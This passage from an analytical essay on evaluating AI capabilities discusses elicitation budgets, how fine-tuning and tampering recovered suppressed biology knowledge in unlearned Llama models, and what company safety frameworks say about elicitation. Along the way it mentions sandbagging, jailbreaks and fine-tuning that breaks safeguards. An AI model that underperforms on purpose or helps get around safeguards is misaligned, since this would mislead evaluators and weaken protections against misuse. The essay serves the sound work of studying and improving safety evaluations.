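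Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a way to express what the model contributes:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

where $C(T_\delta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$, and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length when the program can use the model's weights $\theta$. If the difference is small for a dangerous task, releasing the weights does not make the task much easier. They found a program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, that raised the largest model they tested to 72% on school mathematics problems. With the 7-billion-parameter version, their best score was 67.6% after pretraining but only 1.1% with random weights. They can't calculate the difference itself, because nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program, and the search is especially hard without a pretrained model.

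Even an evaluator who cares only about the attacker's effort needs a control to measure how much the attacker gains from this particular model. If DINOv2 gives the same depth maps for the same effort, withholding Stable Diffusion would not stop anyone from getting them.

The argument for keeping the distinction is that evaluators can't test every attack, so they have to predict what someone else could do from trials with a few datasets and amounts of compute. Donoway and colleagues argue that drawing out a latent ability may take very little data and compute, which puts it within reach of people with few resources, while teaching a new one takes more, and the amount is easier to predict. A failed attempt with little data and compute is therefore more reassuring if there is good reason to think the ability is absent.

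The distinction also affects which defences could work. If the model already has a dangerous ability, tuning on harmless examples may be enough to bring it out, much as tuning on masks of furniture helped Stable Diffusion outline other objects. If an attacker has to teach the ability, they need suitable data, and restricting that data could help. Customers of a closed model might reach a latent ability through an unusual prompt, but they can't train the model on millions of examples.

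When a safety decision concerns one model, one task and an attacker with known resources, it is enough to know what resources the tuning requires. But safety decisions usually also have to cover attackers with different data, budgets or access, and then it helps to know how much of the result came from the tuning.

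## How extraction results should bound an estimate of capability

Evaluators can make only a few extraction attempts, but their conclusions must also hold for people with more labels, more computing power or better ideas. An evaluator can easily mistake the failure of one method for a limit of the model. Defining capability relative to the resources available for extraction helps to avoid this mistake.

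### Capability at a budget

A model's capability on a task $T$ at a budget $b$ is the best score that any method within that budget can reach:

$$\kappa_T(b) = \max_{m\,:\,\text{cost}(m)\,\le\,b} s_T(m)$$

Here $m$ is a method, such as a prompt, a probe or a fine-tuning run, and $s_T(m)$ is the score the model gets with that method. A method must stay within every limit in the elicitation budget, including those on labels and access.

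Every method a tester has tried is one of the candidates for the maximum, so its score is a lower bound on $\kappa_T(b)$. A failed attempt shows only that one candidate scores badly. If a tester tries 50 prompts and the best one scores 12%, the capability is at least 12%, and a 51st prompt might still score 60%. Testers can't try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

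The lower bound is reliable only if the score is. If a tester tries 50 methods and reports the best result on the same examples, part of that result is luck. The tester should instead choose the method on one set of examples and score it on another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, likewise advises evaluators to account for statistical uncertainty and to use suitable controls and baselines.

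Test results can put a statistical upper limit on a model's success rate with a particular extraction method, which people may misread as a limit on the model itself. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 hard cybersecurity challenges from start to finish. If its true success rate on such challenges were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{13}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 21%. If the challenges are a fair sample, Google can therefore be fairly confident that the model, set up as it was, solves fewer than about a fifth of such challenges. That limit may not hold after fine-tuning or with better tools.

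### Three methods on the same generator

Du and colleagues extracted surface normals from Stable Diffusion using a linear probe, LoRA and full fine-tuning, each with four amounts of labelled data. The table gives the mean errors in degrees. The last row, calculated from the others, gives the lowest error any run reached with that many labels or fewer.

| Method | 250 labels | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels | 16,000 labels |
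|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 29.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 34.4 | 25.2 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| LoRA | 27.7 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Best so far | 27.7 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 20.3 |

Since these are errors, each result shows that the error can get at least that low. With the smallest set of labels, LoRA already had a lower error than the probe reached with 64 times as many. The probe improved by less than one degree over that range, so a tester who used only the probe might reasonably have mistaken its limit for Stable Diffusion's.

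Using two methods would not necessarily have corrected the mistake. With 16,000 labels, the probe and full fine-tuning gave errors within a degree of each other, so they seem to be independent measurements of the same limit. Suppose a company had decided to act if anyone could get the error below 25 degrees. All eight results from those two methods would have been above that threshold, but LoRA got below it with 1,000 labels.

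The result for full fine-tuning shows most clearly that a failed attempt does not set an upper bound on capability. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it could in principle make exactly the change that LoRA makes and at least match LoRA's error of 20.3 degrees. With the same 4,000 labels, it ended at 28.0 degrees. Du and colleagues report that all the runs had converged, so full fine-tuning had settled on a worse solution than one it could have reached.

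Someone with 16,000 labels can ignore 12,000 of them, so LoRA's slight rise from 20.3 to 21.3 degrees doesn't mean that the capability fell. For the same reason, the last row of the table can never rise as labels are added. Full fine-tuning also did worse with 4,000 labels than with 1,000, and a tester should have taken this as a sign that at least one of its runs was far from the best possible. The table has one figure for each setting, so some of these reversals may be chance differences between runs.

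Even 20.3 degrees is only the best result found so far, and LoRA could have failed. When Du and colleagues applied LoRA only to the middle block of the network, training never converged. They also tried methods closer to ordinary prompting. In one, they asked InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, to turn a photograph into a surface normal map, but it returned something close to the original picture.

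The budget also has at least two parts, memory and computing time. Training with LoRA used up to 63% of the graphics card's memory, full fine-tuning 87% and the probe 29%. On a card with half the memory, only the probe would have fitted without further memory-saving techniques. LoRA took about 15,000 steps to converge, or roughly four and a half hours at the speed Du and colleagues report, so computing time would have been an obstacle for very few people.

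### From a lower bound to an upper estimate

No finite set of attempts can prove an upper bound, but a company still has to decide whether a model is safe to release. It can instead produce an upper estimate, a score it has good reason to think attackers won't exceed.

Extraction attempts should differ in kind, because ten similar prompts may all fail for the same reason. Che and colleagues tested 11 attacks on language models and found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in success, and that attacks with similar algorithms tended to succeed on the same models. A few well-chosen attacks can therefore represent many. In these tests, the best predictions of worst-case vulnerability usually combined attacks from several families.

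The tester should run each method at several budgets and plot the best score so far. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the estimate has to allow for an attacker with a larger one. A flat curve offers some reassurance, but Du and colleagues' probe shows that a single flat curve is weak evidence.

Calibration turns the best score into an estimate of what the attempts missed. The tester applies the same methods to models with a known hidden ability, such as password-locked models, and records the share of the gap they recover. One simple way to use this is

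$$U = s_0 + \frac{s_{\text{best}} - s_0}{R_{\text{low}}} + M$$

where $s_0$ is the score before extraction, $s_{\text{best}}$ the best score after it, $R_{\text{low}}$ the smallest share that the methods recovered in calibration, and $M$ a margin for later techniques. Suppose a model scores 10% at first and 45% after fine-tuning, and the methods never recovered less than 70% of a known gap. The corrected score is 10 + 35/0.7 = 60%. With a margin of 10 points, the upper estimate is 70%. If the company's threshold is 65%, it should act as though the model might have reached it, although the highest score anyone has seen is 45%.

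The formula doesn't help when extraction fails completely, because a gain of zero divided by anything is still zero. In that case, the useful figure is how often the methods detect an ability that is present. Even if they found all of 20 planted abilities, they could still miss up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Natural abilities are probably harder to find than planted ones, so the methods may miss more of those.

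The margin for later techniques is the hardest part to justify. One way to set it is to look at how much new methods have improved on old ones with the same model. In 2023, Bhattad and colleagues extracted surface normals from StyleGAN by searching for a fixed offset. Later that year, Du and colleagues' LoRA method roughly halved one of the two reported error measures on the same 500 generated pictures. A margin of a few per cent would have been much too small, and a margin for published weights would have to hold for years.

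### Matching the budget to the attacker's access

What an attacker can do with a model depends on their access to it, so the tester should attempt extraction with the same access.

| Access | Who has it | What the tester should at least try |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Customers of a closed model | Varied prompts and inputs, repeated attempts and outside tools, with a tuned copy as a stress test |
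| A fine-tuning service | Customers who can upload training examples | Tuning through the service, on harmless as well as harmful examples |
| The weights | Anyone, if the developer publishes them; otherwise a thief or an insider | Probes, LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, at the budget of the best-funded plausible attacker |

Access to a fine-tuning service is closer to full access than it may look. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed model. A company that offers fine-tuning should not rely on an estimate of capability based only on prompting.

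A closed model may need more than one capability estimate. Its behaviour under prompting matters most when the company decides what to offer customers, but the company should consider what a thief could do with the weights when it decides how well to guard them.

### Whether tampering predicts unseen prompt attacks

A tester who uses the tuned copy in the table has an advantage over an attacker who is a customer and can only write prompts. Che and colleagues compare giving testers this advantage to designing a building to withstand several times its expected load. They tested whether tampering with a model's weights or activations could predict the success of prompt attacks that the evaluator had not seen.

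They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, and applied eight unlearning methods, which try to suppress chosen knowledge through further training. The target was biology knowledge that could be used for harm. They saved eight copies from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which included disturbing the activations, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on either Wikipedia text or biology papers.

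The table shows percentage scores for five of the methods on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing gives 25%. The original model scored 70%, so the reader can calculate how much of the suppressed performance each kind of attack recovered.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by prompts | Recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
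| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 5% | 91% |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 30% | 102% |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 18% | 70% |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 3% | 85% |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 2% | 19% |

Fine-tuning undid most of the effect of representation rerouting, which an evaluator who used only prompts would have judged nearly perfect. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but it also damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

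For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two attacks that fine-tuned on biology text did at least as well as the best prompt attack. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. This supports using a fine-tuned score as a cautious estimate of what unseen prompts could achieve, although five exceptions in 65 are too many to call it an upper bound. Prompt attacks also beat tampering on the untouched Llama model, raising its score to 75%, compared with 71% for tampering.

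Gentler tampering was better for a different task, predicting which models are most vulnerable to prompts. Disturbing the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text all correlated with the success of prompt attacks. The correlations were weaker for the secret attacks, but deleting weights and tuning on Wikipedia still had some predictive value. Che and colleagues also predicted a model's worst result under prompt attack from its results under four other attacks. Using tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

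The evidence is narrow. All 65 models descend from one original, and 64 are snapshots from eight training processes, so they are not independent samples. Che and colleagues ran similar tests on nine Llama models with different refusal training. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. In the main test, the original model could already express the relevant knowledge in text. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning an image generator predicts what unseen prompts can get from it, and an ability that has never had an output format may behave quite differently.

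### What the companies' frameworks say about elicitation

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, nearly calls for an upper estimate. Google seeks to test models with appropriate scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), computing power when the model is used, and "other augmentations", so that the results cover systems people are likely to build with the model. It may also adjust its alert thresholds or test more often if rapid progress makes the safety buffer inadequate. The section on evaluations sets no minimum budget and doesn't mention fine-tuning.

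Google concludes that evaluations must be conservative, since others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. It makes an exception for machine-learning research, where it doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than Google does, so it can use its own progress as evidence. This argument is good when the tester puts in at least as much effort as anyone else, because the best score found is then close to what others could get. It doesn't apply to perceptual abilities or virus design, which a company may never have tried to extract.

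According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation on a frontier model as a lower bound on the model's capability. It combines scalable evaluations that need few resources with less frequent, more rigorous ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a research category, meaning an area that doesn't yet meet its criteria for tracking but for which OpenAI is developing better elicitation techniques.

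OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal tests and expert assessments of its upcoming model Astra, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI acted on that possibility in August 2026 without waiting for a test to prove that the model had them, so an upper estimate of capability should be able to trigger this kind of decision.

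Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies more on argument and review. Anthropic promises significant effort to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The main text sets no standard for elicitation. An earlier version allowed deployment if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but didn't quantify that distance.

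Parts of Anthropic's current policy could make up for some of this. The company publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, so it has a regular occasion to retest older models with newer methods. It also wants outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. For the most serious weapons threshold, its recommendations to the industry cover attackers who steal or modify the weights, so in practice estimates need to include fine-tuning.

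A safety and security framework posted by METR (2025) has the most explicit wording on elicitation. It organizes its safeguards around "systemic risk", the EU's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The framework requires state-of-the-art elicitation so that evaluators don't underestimate a model, along with open-ended testing and appropriate safety margins. The "state of the art" standard rises as methods improve, but it doesn't specify how much effort to put into elicitation, so a tester could use the best available technique for only one afternoon.

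These documents agree that a single test can underestimate a model. None of the passages on evaluation gives a figure for the margin or calls for a curve over budgets, so a reader can't check whether a company has done enough. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on general elicitation, elicitation for cybersecurity and elicitation for harmful manipulation. A company could easily add the budget, the methods that failed and the recovery on calibration models to sections like these.

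### When to stop looking

Critics of this approach can fairly object that the search has no natural end, because evaluators can always try another method or a larger budget. If a rule required more elicitation after every reassuring result, evaluators could never clear a model.

The definition avoids part of this problem because it always refers to a particular budget. A control model gives a sensible maximum for that budget. If an attacker could bring a freely available model up to the dangerous level for \$1 million, anyone willing to spend that much wouldn't need the new model, so testing it at \$5 million would reveal little about the danger its release adds. This rule shares the weakness that Wallace and colleagues saw in judging a release only by what it adds.

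Below that maximum, a company can stop when capable outsiders no longer find more than its own testers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes such a comparison. To find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards, the company wanted an in-house method that would at least match the combined findings of hundreds of people in its bug-bounty programme. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September 2026. In October, it announced that it had met the goal.

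That comparison concerned safeguards, but the same rule would work for hidden abilities. A developer could offer outside groups a fixed budget and a reward for any score above its own best. If several strong groups tried and failed, further searching would probably add little. The exercise could also show the developer an important method it hadn't known about, such as LoRA. The rule is weaker against attackers with more money or access than the outside groups had, and developers will always have to use judgement in setting a margin for them.

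### Scores that ordinary users would never reach

Fine-tuning results can overstate what customers can get from a closed model by prompting it. After representation rerouting, Che and colleagues' Llama model scored 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% under the best tampering attack. A company that treated 66% as the risk from prompts might refuse to release a useful model or add filters that block harmless requests.

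Evaluators should publish both the prompt-only score and the fine-tuned score, with the budget for each. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* makes a similar case for reporting tests from before and after a company adds safeguards, and finds that most companies don't do this. Tests without safeguards show what the model could do if someone got around them, and tests with safeguards show whether they work. Likewise, the prompt-only score describes the product today, and the fine-tuned score matters if the weights leak or someone finds a much better prompt.

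How far a company should act on the higher figure depends on the harm the ability could do. For most perceptual abilities, a company could reasonably release a closed generator based on a thorough prompt-only search. For help with biological weapons, the fine-tuned score is the better guide, because wrongly judging a model safe does far more harm than adding an unnecessary filter. Secret prompts beat fine-tuning on five models in Che and colleagues' study, which is a reason not to dismiss the fine-tuned score as needlessly pessimistic.

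The objection is harder to answer when fine-tuning teaches the ability, so the tester should report a control model's score alongside the fine-tuned one.

### Abilities that nobody thought to test

The most serious objection is that capability at a given budget is defined only after someone has chosen the task $T$. A tester can therefore spend millions of dollars bounding a model's skill at hacking without learning that it can tell where a photograph was taken.

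One reply is to work backwards from harm. Google derives its critical levels by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities each would need. A tester then has to list only what an attacker would need from a generator, not everything it can do. This list is much shorter, but it misses harms that nobody foresaw and harms outside the chosen domains, such as tracking individuals.

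A developer could also start from the training task, list information that would make it easier, such as depth for a network that removes noise from photographs, and test the model for each item. Linear probes suit a broad first search because, once the developer has recorded the activations for a set of pictures, testing another property takes only new labels and very little training. A probe can badly underestimate an ability, as happened in Du and colleagues' work, so a weak result should be followed by a stronger test.

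Open-ended testing, which the framework posted by METR requires, doesn't need a list of abilities to test. Testers with varied backgrounds explore a model without a fixed task, much as its users will after release. But a few dozen testers can't match the variety of millions of users. Google also learns from monitoring its models after release. Users' experiments with o3 show how quickly the public can discover an ability.

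None of these replies can guarantee that a dangerous ability is on the list. If someone discovers one after release, the developer of a closed model can still add a safeguard, but the weights of an open-weight model are already public. For open-weight models, the broad search therefore has to happen before release.
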